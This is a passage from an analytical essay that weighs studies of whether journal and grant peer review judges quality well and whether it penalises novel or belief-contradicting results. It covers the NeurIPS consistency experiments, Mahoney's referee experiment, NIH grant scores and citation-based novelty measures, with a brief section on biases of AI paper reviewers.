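This sounds worse than it is, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had picked their 62 at random from the papers that were eventually published somewhere, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Editors desk-rejected roughly three-quarters of all the manuscripts, so on average they would have desk-rejected 10 or 11 of any 14 picked at random. The figures are no evidence that the journals could recognise the most influential papers, or that they were hostile to them.

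Siler and his colleagues suspected that gatekeepers have trouble with unconventional work. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) replied for the *British Medical Journal*, where she was executive editor, that it is hard to be certain what the rejections mean without looking closely at the individual articles. She added that critics confuse two jobs. Specialists check whether a study was done properly, while editors choose what will matter to their readers. Her journal's editors choose articles for their effect on clinical practice, not for citations. An editor who desk-rejects a paper for lack of interest has therefore not judged whether its claims are true.

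The evidence from ecology is more favourable to journals. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed researchers about the submission history of their papers in 146 journals and received 10,580 usable replies. Rejected papers that moved to a journal of similar standing gained 16% fewer citations than the median paper submitted first to that journal. Of those that moved to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% were cited more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them.

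Paine and Fox also report that 9.2% of rejected papers became "high-impact", which they count as a low rate of error. A high-impact paper is one in the top tenth for citations in the journal that finally published it. By that definition, about 10% of all papers are high-impact, so rejected papers became high-impact almost as often as any others. Earlier rejection therefore barely predicted whether a paper would be among the most cited in the journal that finally published it, which was usually a lesser one.

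The survey also missed papers that were never published. Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, searched for 456 manuscripts rejected by a journal of social simulation and could trace only 183, of which 46 had appeared in journals in the Web of Science, a major citation index. Some of the other 273 had probably changed too much to be recognized, but others may never have been published. If those unpublished papers were mostly poor, Paine and Fox understate how well journals choose, but some may have been sound papers whose authors gave up, and nobody has counted that loss.

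### Comparing work that met the same fate

A paper's citations depend partly on where it appears, so a difference in citations between accepted and rejected papers reflects both the reviewers' judgment and the effects of their decision. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha avoided this problem by studying only funded grants. They tested whether review panels' scores predicted what each of 137,215 research grants produced, using grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH scores are percentiles, and lower is better.

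Among applicants with similar publication records, earlier grants and institutions, a review score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer papers in the top 1% for citations. Reviewers had evidently noticed something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' records.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and concluded that the scores discriminated poorly among them. Both results can be right, because citations vary so widely between grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, and 15 per cent of that average is only about 44 citations. A funder awarding thousands of grants would gain from following the scores, but they help little in choosing between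 two good proposals.

Neither analysis covers the applications NIH rejected, which would include any suppressed ideas. One small hint about them comes from the proposals that NIH staff occasionally fund out of order. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and within that group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The staff who overrode the reviewers seem to have chosen well, though they only had to pick a few exceptions and didn't have to rank the rest.

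The closest equivalent for journals comes from economics, where David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) matched nearly 30,000 submissions at four leading journals to later citations. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed them closely. But when referees rated two papers equally, the one by a more prolific author received more citations. Editors only partly allowed for this, discounting the prolific authors' extra citations by up to 80%. Either referees demand more of well-known economists, or well-known economists' papers are cited more than their quality warrants. Card and DellaVigna surveyed specialists and found no sign that prolific authors were over-cited.

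### Sending the same paper to two committees

Researchers can also repeat a review and see whether the decision changes. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and 2021, each time giving about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the second experiment and compares them with those of the first.

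| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The overall rate of disagreement makes the process look more consistent than it is, because both committees reject most papers and so agree on many easy cases. A paper accepted by one committee had only an even chance of being accepted by the other. If decisions had been random in 2021, the second committee would have rejected about 77% of the papers the first accepted. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the process did not become more arbitrary.

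The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues expect that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. If that holds for journals, rejection by a journal that accepts 5% of submissions is weaker evidence about a paper's quality than the journal's prestige suggests.

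The organisers showed some of the people in charge of split papers what the other committee had written. They called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of their answers, and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some committees had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other committee missed.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 experiment, which they had run, to find where the disagreement came from. They treated each score as a sum:

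score = quality all reviewers see + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

Fitting the model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for reviewers' shared view of a paper, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. After a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

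Cortes and Lawrence then counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

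Part of that contrast may be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have high scores and a correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies. Li and Agha found the reverse pattern at NIH, where scores separated proposals best among the most highly rated. The NeurIPS result is therefore weak evidence that reviewers in general cannot recognise excellence.

High agreement between the committees would not have proved that they chose well. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. Reviewers who shared a mistaken belief about their field might also agree and choose badly. Neither experiment sorted papers by whether they contradicted accepted views, so nobody knows whether the committees disagreed more or less often about those papers.

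### Published articles sent back to their journals

The most famous test of consistency is much smaller. In a study published in 1982, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published, replaced the authors' distinguished affiliations with invented obscure ones, and resubmitted the articles to the same journals. Lorig (2026), who wants to abolish journals, recounts the outcome in *Publishing Without Journals*. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that the articles had appeared before. Nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

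Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under the original affiliations, so their result doesn't prove prejudice against obscure institutions, though readers often take it as proof. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of it. Suppose the journals rejected 80% of everything they received. If they decided at random, they would reject at least eight of nine articles 44% of the time. If they were as consistent as the NeurIPS committees, and accepted about half of the papers an earlier panel had chosen, they would reject that many only 2% of the time. So either these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS, or the change of affiliation contributed to the rejections.

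It's also unclear which verdict was wrong. The flaws the second reviewers reported may have been real, in which case the first reviewers should have caught them. Somebody would have had to repeat the original research to find out.

Later studies with larger samples also find that acceptance rates rise with prestige. Researchers analysed more than 110,000 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*, and the University of Vermont reports that the journals accepted 11.6% of manuscripts from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% of those from the least prestigious. The researchers could not assess the manuscripts' quality, so the gap may reflect better work, deference to famous names or both.

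Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, came closer to separating these explanations. They studied ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Reviewers' scores settle most cases, and an official called an area chair decides the rest. Among 10,416 borderline submissions from 2019 to 2025, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same scores. Reviewing at ICLR is double-blind, but authors may post their papers online beforehand. The gap was 3.4 points for papers that had been posted and 0.2 points for the rest. The overall gap did not pass a stricter statistical test in these years, but a gap of 2.8 points in 2026 did.

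A gap in acceptance at equal scores could still be fair, since a chair who reads the whole paper may notice merits that the scores don't reflect. If chairs were instead demanding more of outsiders, the outsiders' accepted papers should have been unusually good. Card and other economists had found this pattern for women, whose papers received about a quarter more citations than similar papers by men with the same referee assessments. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find it at ICLR, where borderline papers from less prestigious institutions received fewer citations than the others, whether accepted or rejected. But famous institutions attract citations for reasons besides merit, which could hide a higher standard for outsiders.

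A penalty of one or two points on a borderline paper is small, and it matters far less to the author than which committee happens to receive the paper.

### Whether hard reviewing improves a paper

Besides selecting papers, reviewers ask for changes, which may improve the papers that get through. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used language models to break down the correspondence between reviewers and authors for 8,000 papers in *Nature Communications*. Papers that received stronger criticism, more substantial comments and more demanding requests for revision had more citations three years after publication. The difference was largest when the strong criticism concerned a paper's concepts or its claim to novelty.

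This is mildly encouraging for researchers who write unconventional papers, because a paper can draw fierce objections to its central claim and still become influential. It does not show that the objections helped. All 8,000 papers were accepted, and an editor who accepts a paper despite harsh reviews probably sees something unusually promising in it. Harsh reviews would then be associated with promise among accepted papers even if no author had revised anything. Important papers may also attract more careful reviewers.

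Casnici and colleagues found that manuscripts rejected after several rounds of review, with longer reports or more disagreement between reviewers, later received more citations. They suggest that review had improved the manuscripts. But how much authors revise after a rejection seems to vary. Casnici and colleagues describe earlier work on 101 papers that a dermatology journal had rejected and other journals later published. Authors had adopted at least one of the first reviewers' suggestions in 82% of them. By contrast, 94% of papers rejected by a chemistry journal appeared elsewhere more or less unchanged.

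### Why citations do not settle the matter

None of these studies shows that the claims reviewers accept are more often true. Citations measure attention, and scientists refuting a paper have to cite it. An alarming claim is likely to attract refutations as well as support. A survey by *Nature* found that the most-cited papers in science tend to describe widely used methods, not breakthroughs. A study can also be correct and useful to doctors even if few researchers have reason to cite it.

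Acceptance can raise citations by itself. Suppose two papers are equally good, but one is chosen by lot to appear in *The Lancet* and the other goes to a specialist journal. If appearing in *The Lancet* doubles a paper's readership, the first may get twice as many citations, and anyone checking later would conclude that the editors had chosen well. Paine and Fox call this the halo effect and tried to limit it by comparing papers within the same journal. The effect doesn't apply to Li and Agha's grants, which were all funded, but their study still measured attention.

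Asking more experts does not give a firm standard either. The biologist Adam Eyre-Walker and a colleague compared scientists' opinions of published papers, citation counts and the standing of the journals, and found that all three measured merit poorly. Olena's *Useless Peer Review?* quotes Eyre-Walker's statement that scientists are probably the best judges of science but are "pretty bad at it".

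Replication, in which a new team repeats a study, is a better test of truth than citation counts. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) used large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals, and found that papers whose findings failed to replicate had been cited more than papers whose findings held up. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. A reviewer who predicts citations well may therefore be unable to tell which findings are true. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggested that reviewers may relax their standards when a result is interesting, which would make journals a less reliable check on striking claims.

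They also noted that experts predict fairly well which findings will replicate. Specialists may therefore know enough to filter papers well, even if journals don't fully use that knowledge. Besides judging whether a result is likely to hold, a reviewer has to weigh its importance, originality and fit with the journal.

The NeurIPS experiment offers a little direct evidence on errors. When the committees split on a paper in 2021, the organisers accepted it unless the rejecting committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four of the 203 split papers on these grounds. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Most of the rejections that a second committee would have reversed were therefore not based on demonstrable mistakes. But the four cases show that one committee can accept a paper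 with a fatal error that another finds.

Counting later corrections and retractions would not be a good substitute for replication. A prominent journal has more readers looking for mistakes, so its papers could have more corrections even if they contained fewer errors.

A decisive study would collect papers before journals decided on them, record the reviewers' scores, and replicate a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected papers, without telling the replication teams which were which. If 60% of the accepted findings and 40% of the rejected ones held up, about 100 replications in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Testing whether reviewers judge unconventional claims less accurately than ordinary ones would take roughly four times as many papers in total, because researchers would have to compare the gap in replication rates between accepted and rejected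 papers across the two kinds of claim.

Such a study would be expensive but possible. Many rejected papers are public as preprints, which authors post online before review. ICLR's archive also holds the scores and text of thousands of rejected submissions, and researchers could rerun a sample of the experiments at each score level.

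## Whether reviewers mark down results that contradict their beliefs

Researchers can test reviewers for prejudice without replicating any studies. They write one manuscript, change only its result, and send the versions to different reviewers. If reviewers of one version consistently rate the methods lower, the result must be the reason, because the methods are identical.

### Mahoney's behaviourists

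For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney approached 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists relied heavily on rewards to change people's behaviour. Their critics had begun to argue that rewards can backfire. For example, a child who gets prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest once the prizes stop. Nearly all behaviourists denied this.

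Mahoney invented an experiment that tested the claim on preschool children. One group received toy prizes for solving puzzles, while another just played with the puzzles. Some weeks after the prizes stopped, the children could play freely again. In one version of the manuscript, the prize group then did better than the other, as behaviourists expected. In a second version, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that the prize group did worse. A third had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one version and contradicting it in the other.

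Sixty-seven referees replied and rated the paper on scales from 0 to 6. On the recommendation scale, 0 meant rejection, 2 major revisions, 4 minor revisions and 6 acceptance.

| Version | Mean rating of methods | Mean recommendation | Referees who noticed an accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result agreed with behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Result disagreed | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
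| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The error was a typing mistake in the methods section, which said the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three. That is impossible, and the results covered twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read results that agreed with their beliefs pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read results that contradicted them.

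Referees who saw no results rated the paper as highly as those who saw results they agreed with. Agreeable results therefore apparently didn't help the paper, while disagreeable ones hurt it a lot, although people usually cite the experiment as proof that reviewers reward papers that agree with them. Versions with ambiguous results were rated lowest, whichever side the discussion favoured. Referees also didn't always look harder for mistakes in papers they disliked. Most thought poorly of the ambiguous paper that argued against behaviourism, but few noticed its error.

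The groups were also very small, with 12 and 14 referees, so the true gap in recommendations between the agreeable and disagreeable versions could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 2.7 points. All the referees belonged to one school of thought. Mahoney had no group of anti-behaviourists, who should have preferred the opposite version, so he could not rule out that the swapped graph would have looked less convincing to referees of any school.

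Even referees who read the same version of a paper hardly agreed about its methods. Their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they had predicted 0.69. A result that contradicted a referee's beliefs was therefore only one of many things that could get a paper rejected.

Mahoney thought referees were wrong to prefer results that confirm a theory. He argued that a successful prediction cannot prove a theory, while a failed one can count decisively against it, so results that contradict a theory should be especially welcome. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) starts from a similar premise, that scientists value work that changes their beliefs. One of Mahoney's referees may have felt the same way. This referee, who had seen no results, wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse, which was the outcome behaviourists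 denied.

### Unconventional treatments and null results

Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow varied the treatment instead of the result. Ernst's *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* describes how they recruited 398 reviewers to assess a short report on an obesity treatment. Half received a version about hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, and half received a version about homeopathic sulphur. Homeopaths often dilute a substance until little or none of it remains, so most doctors would find it very hard to believe that the sulphur worked.

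The journalist Geoff Watts reported that reviewers rated the sulphur paper significantly lower for importance. But their scores for the two versions did not differ significantly on eight specific points, including methodology. Garrow was surprised that the overall gap was so small. He thought an orthodox journal had a good chance of accepting a sound trial of an unconventional treatment. He also thought journals publish few such trials because researchers do few.

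The lower mark for importance is odd if one takes the scale literally, because its lowest point was "trivial even if true" and it would be important if homeopathic sulphur suppressed appetite. The reviewers probably gave the paper a low mark because they did not believe it. Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, objected to calling this bias and asked whether there had been any scientific reason to expect the treatment to work.

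Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested whether reviewers prefer positive results, using a question on which doctors had no settled view. They invented a trial of whether patients having bone or joint surgery should take antibiotics for another 24 hours afterwards, or whether a dose beforehand was enough. In one version the longer course helped, and in the other it made no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from EASE, an association of science editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one version. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. Most of the gap came from one journal, where the figures were 98% and 71%, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. At the other journal they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

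The reviewers also scored the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical. Part of that gap could be fair, because a trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, and that objection doesn't apply to a trial that found a difference. But Emerson and her colleagues had also planted the same five errors in the same places in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. They were more careful with the null result, but still missed more than four of the five errors on average.

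Beliefs about medicine may not be the whole explanation. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers received the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version higher and missed more of its planted errors. Reviewers may check a paper less carefully when it makes a good first impression, whatever the reason.

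A later trial found a smaller effect. Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz, who organised a 2015 psychology conference, slipped an invented abstract among the real submissions. The 127 reviewers rated it about 1 point higher out of 10 when its result was statistically significant, a difference the organisers thought too small to have changed acceptance rates much. Ratings were no different when the abstract described a replication rather than an original study. Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, points out that a 300-word abstract leaves reviewers little to judge besides the result, which may have enlarged the effect. But these psychologists may also have been unusually alert to publication bias, which would have reduced it.

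Mahoney's gap in methods ratings was about 0.8 standard deviations, while Emerson's gap in methods scores and the conference reviewers' gap in overall ratings were both roughly 0.4. Mahoney had so few referees that a gap much below 0.8 would not have been statistically significant, so his figure is probably inflated. The later figures are probably a better guide to how much reviewers favour clear results, but they are weaker evidence of how reviewers treat results that contradict their beliefs, because a null result challenges a reviewer less than evidence against their own theory does.

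### Believers and sceptics judge the same experiment

In 1993 Jonathan Koehler published an experiment that, unlike Mahoney's, included opposing camps. He asked 195 parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar phenomena, and 131 sceptics to judge an invented telepathy experiment in which a "receiver" tried to pick up information from a "sender" elsewhere. He varied both the result and the quality of the methods, including how the experimenters randomised the material and how well they separated the sender and receiver.

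*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) reports that parapsychologists and sceptics each gave better ratings to experiments whose results they agreed with. The effect was larger among sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, sceptics criticised the well-designed experiment less than the poor one, while parapsychologists criticised both equally. Only 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, which left about ten sceptics for each version, so the comparison between the camps is uncertain.

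Koehler also tested whether belief alone could produce the effect, using participants who had no career or reputation at stake. He gave them weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them studies of high or low quality. They rated studies higher when the results matched their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong.

*Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies* reports a simpler test. One hundred people with a background in psychology read nearly identical abstracts that described the findings as either neuroscience or parapsychology. They rated the neuroscience version as stronger, more valid and more reliable. Participants who were more inclined to believe in the paranormal rated the parapsychology abstract higher.

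*Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) reviews experiments of this kind, including one in which Charles Lord and colleagues showed two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. One study found that executions deter murder, and the other found that they do not. One compared different states, and the other compared the same states before and after a change in the law. Lord and his colleagues swapped which design produced which result for half the students. Each side preferred whichever design had supported its view.

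MacCoun found that the effect is reliable among people with extreme views but hard to reproduce among moderates. An editor could therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing reviewers who have not taken a strong position. That is harder when a paper challenges a whole field, as the solvent study did.

### When doubting the methods is reasonable

Koehler's sceptics could say they had good reason to distrust evidence for telepathy. A reader who starts with a low opinion of a claim should end with a lower opinion than someone who started out undecided, even if both read the same evidence correctly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, puts it this way:

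odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio

Suppose a toxicologist thinks there is a 1% chance that a solvent damages kidneys, while a colleague thinks there is a 50% chance. Both read a study whose result is ten times as likely if the solvent is harmful as if it is safe. The first should now put the chance of harm at about 9% and the second at about 91%, so they still disagree sharply even though neither has made a mistake.

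MacCoun accepts that prior beliefs can have this effect on a conclusion. He also accepts that people can reasonably differ about how sure they must be before accepting a claim. He gives a formula for that threshold:

required probability = F ÷ (F + M)

F is how bad it would be to accept a false claim, and M is how bad it would be to reject a true one. A reviewer who thinks a false alarm about the solvent would be nine times as bad as a missed danger should want 90% confidence, while one who thinks the reverse should be satisfied with 10%. The two can fairly give opposite recommendations on the same paper. But in MacCoun's view, neither difference justifies disagreement about the likelihood ratio, which describes how strong the evidence is. By that standard, Mahoney's and Emerson's referees were biased because they rated identical methods differently, while the reviewers of the homeopathy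 paper did fairly well.

Others would answer that an improbable result is evidence of a faulty method. If a bathroom scale shows that someone has lost 20 kilograms overnight, it is reasonable to suspect the scale, even if it seemed to work yesterday. Reviewers see only a description of an experiment, so a surprising result may be their only sign that something went wrong.

The argument holds up in a worked example, in which three people reason correctly about the same paper and still disagree about its quality. Suppose 80% of solvent studies are sound, and sound studies give the right answer 95% of the time. The rest have a hidden flaw and are equally likely to find harm or no harm. A new study finds harm. The toxicologist who gave harm a 1% chance should lower the probability that the study is sound from 80% to 32%. The undecided colleague should stay at 80%, and someone who was already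 99% sure of harm should go up to 88%.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, however. All three readers should agree that the result is about six times as likely if the solvent is harmful as if it is safe. Their prior beliefs affect whether they think this study went wrong, but not the factor by which its result should raise their odds that the solvent is harmful. If the flaws in different studies are unrelated, four studies that find harm would raise the sceptical toxicologist's estimate from 1% to about 93%, but only if journals publish them.

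Parapsychology gives good reason to take hidden flaws seriously. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) treats the field as a natural experiment, in which researchers study something most scientists think does not exist, yet produce evidence for it about as easily as other scientists do for ordinary phenomena. If telepathy is not real, meeting the usual standards must guarantee less than people assume. Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, replies that if sceptics demand special standards for telepathy, nobody knows what evidence would satisfy them, and the inconsistency may damage scientific testing itself. Reviewers could meet part of that complaint by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

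Reviewers' existing beliefs can reasonably affect how likely they think a study is to be correct, but should not affect their judgement of whether it used a suitable method of randomisation. Mahoney's referees rated "methodology" in general, and some may have meant only that they suspected a problem they could not see. The results for the planted errors in Emerson's trial are harder to explain as justified doubt, because the errors were the same whatever the paper found. A reviewer with little time might sensibly look harder at a paper that seems wrong, but if every reviewer does this, journals will publish more undetected errors in papers with expected results.

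In a later experiment, Lord and his colleagues asked participants to consider how they would have judged each study if it had produced the opposite result. This removed the tendency to mark down results that contradicted their beliefs, while telling people to be unbiased did not. If the participants had been reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs, the exercise should have changed little, because it left those beliefs the same. At least some of the effect was therefore a mistake that people could correct once they saw it. The participants were not reviewers, but an editor could easily put the same question on a review form.

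It is unclear how much that would achieve in practice. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments in working review systems and found that the experimenters' changes often affected how reviewers behaved, but seldom their central judgments. Boudreau also notes that reviewers must assess new claims using what is already known, so they will disagree about unfamiliar work even when nobody is biased. Telling them to ignore everything they believe would leave them little basis for judging it.

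### AI reviewers

The AAAI conference used an AI system to review all 22,977 main-track papers submitted to its 2026 meeting, according to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Researchers can give an AI reviewer many versions of the same paper, but they have mostly varied features other than whether the result contradicts the field. *Prestige over merit* (2025), for example, paired identical texts with authors of different standing. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) changed findings or conclusions so that a paper's reasoning no longer held together, and the automatic reviewers did not detect the changes. Even an AI reviewer that isn't biased against extreme claims offers little protection against bad ones if it misses such changes.

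The wording of a claim affects how AI reviewers score it. *When AI reviews science* (2026) tested manuscripts rewritten in a cautious, neutral or bold style. Across two models, the cautious versions scored 0.39 points lower on average, while the neutral and bold versions scored about the same as the originals. If the same holds for warnings, a paper that describes a danger with proper caveats could score lower than one that leaves them out.

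AI reviewers may also give dissenting authors fewer chances, because a second AI reviewer may repeat the first one's objection to an unpopular result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans. However, AI reviewers differ in generosity. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), four models rated between 80% and 99% of the same 150 papers as at least a weak accept, while two others rated only 7% to 17% that highly.

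*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers might favour positive results because they learn from a literature in which more than 85% of results are positive, and may be poor at recognising failure. This is still a hypothesis.

### An experiment that would vary alarm

None of these experiments varied only how alarming the result was. In Mahoney's, the result that contradicted the referees' beliefs was also the more alarming one, because it implied that a common classroom practice was putting children off learning. His referees could have been reacting to the contradiction or to the alarming implication.

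Two experiments come closer, though their subjects were not reviewing for journals. In one that MacCoun describes, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a medical test for a fictitious enzyme. Students whose results suggested they were at risk examined the test more critically and were more than twice as likely to repeat it. Their caution might have been sensible, but they also thought the disease less serious and more common than other students did, which looks more like self-reassurance. A toxicologist reviewing a solvent paper does not usually face such a personal threat.

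Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tested how people judge offensive findings, such as a claim that developmental disorders are more common among children with parents of the same sex. On a five-point scale for how well the research was conducted, 101 online participants gave offensive studies 3.36 and inoffensive studies 3.76. In a second experiment, paying people to be accurate did not remove the effect. Colombo and his colleagues tried to choose hypotheses that people found equally credible, but one of the three inoffensive ones, that regular breakfasts help keep weight healthy, was much more credible than the rest. Some of the gap may therefore reflect credibility rather than offence. Offence also differs from alarm, since a reader who resents an offensive finding might be grateful for the warning in an alarming one.

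A direct test could use the solvent study. Four versions would report that exposed workers had twice as much kidney disease, with the same methods and statistical precision. In half the copies, the introduction would say that about 3,000 laboratory workers use the solvent, and in the other half that people use it in 300 million homes, which makes the result much more frightening but no less likely to be true. The experimenters would also vary the solvent, using one that most toxicologists consider safe and one that most already suspect of harming kidneys. Comparing the four versions would show how much reviewers react to a result being alarming and how much to it contradicting their beliefs. Four more versions, with no excess of kidney disease, would show whether reviewers simply prefer a clear effect.

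Reviewers could reasonably be keener to publish the paper about 300 million homes because the finding would matter to more people, but that would give them no reason to score its methods differently. Planting errors in both versions would also help, though a careful reviewer might look harder for mistakes when more people are at risk. If reviewers found fewer errors in the frightening version, that would be strong evidence that alarm was making them less careful.

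About 200 reviewers would usually be enough to detect an effect of alarm on methods scores as large as the effect of a positive result in Emerson's trial. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 800. The experimenters would have to deceive the reviewers. Robin Fox, the editor who published the homeopathy trial, thought such deception could damage trust between journals and their reviewers. Emerson and her colleagues reduced that problem by warning reviewers that they might receive a test manuscript in the following year and letting them opt out.

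## Whether novel or risky research is harder to publish or fund

Researchers can avoid deceiving reviewers by studying real submissions. There are usually too many submissions for specialists to judge, so most of these studies use software to score each one's novelty from its keywords or the journals it cites.

### Novel manuscripts at 49 journals

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed 20,538 submissions to the life-science journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submissions to 47 physics journals in 2018. The publishers' data included records of rejected papers, which outsiders seldom see.

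To score a manuscript, Teplitskiy and colleagues took every pair of journals in its reference list and counted how many papers published that year cited both. They compared this count with the number expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling citations between journals ten times while keeping each journal's total the same:

z = (observed joint citations − expected joint citations) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

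A historian using ecologists' methods to estimate how many medieval manuscripts have been lost might cite both an ecology journal and a medieval history journal. If the two journals would appear together in 50 reference lists a year by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, but actually appear together in only 20, the pair scores −6 because 20 is six standard deviations below 50. With the same expected number and standard deviation, two history journals that appear together in 200 lists score +30.

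Teplitskiy and colleagues ranked each manuscript's pairs of cited journals from most unusual to most familiar. They measured novelty by the pair a tenth of the way down the ranking and conventionality by the pair in the middle, so a manuscript can score high on both. If 15 of the historian's 100 pairs join an ecology journal to a history journal and the other 85 join two history journals, the tenth pair is unusual and the fiftieth is familiar. If all 100 pairs were unusual, the manuscript would be just as novel but not at all conventional.

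Teplitskiy and colleagues studied a sample of manuscripts with an average acceptance rate of 32%. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. They concluded that peer review is not inherently conservative.

However, each figure compares manuscripts with similar scores on the other measure, and manuscripts with very unusual pairs tend to have fewer familiar ones. Adding the two estimates together puts the chance of acceptance about 14 points lower for a manuscript that was unusual throughout than for one that was familiar throughout. Overall, these journals seem to have rewarded some novelty in otherwise familiar work, but not a complete departure from it.

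*Cell*, the most prestigious of the journals, was different. Its editors sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review 14.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and they sent the most conventional fifth out 10.2 points less often than the least conventional fifth. They may have wanted to set the journal apart from its competitors, or had more time and expertise to judge unfamiliar work.

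Editors favoured novelty more than reviewers did. Across all the journals, editors sent the most novel fifth of papers out for review 5.6 percentage points more often. Reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty overall, although physics journal reviewers were about 6 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth. In their final decisions, editors accepted 7.0 points more of the most novel fifth than of the least novel, even among papers with equally favourable reviews. At *Cell* the gap was 18.1 points.

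Teplitskiy and colleagues found that mainstream reviewers, whom Horrobin had expected to be the obstacle, neither rated novel manuscripts lower than others nor disagreed more about them. Their measure was crude, though, because it counted any recommendation short of rejection as favourable. A reviewer who demanded a complete rewrite counted the same as one who wanted to publish the paper immediately.

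Missing papers are a more serious weakness. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly calculated novelty from the published versions of papers, so they left out rejected manuscripts they could not find in print. They could not trace 46.1% of *Cell*'s rejected submissions, compared with 4.9% of its accepted ones. The physics publisher received 44,350 manuscripts in 2018, and most of them were not in the analysis.

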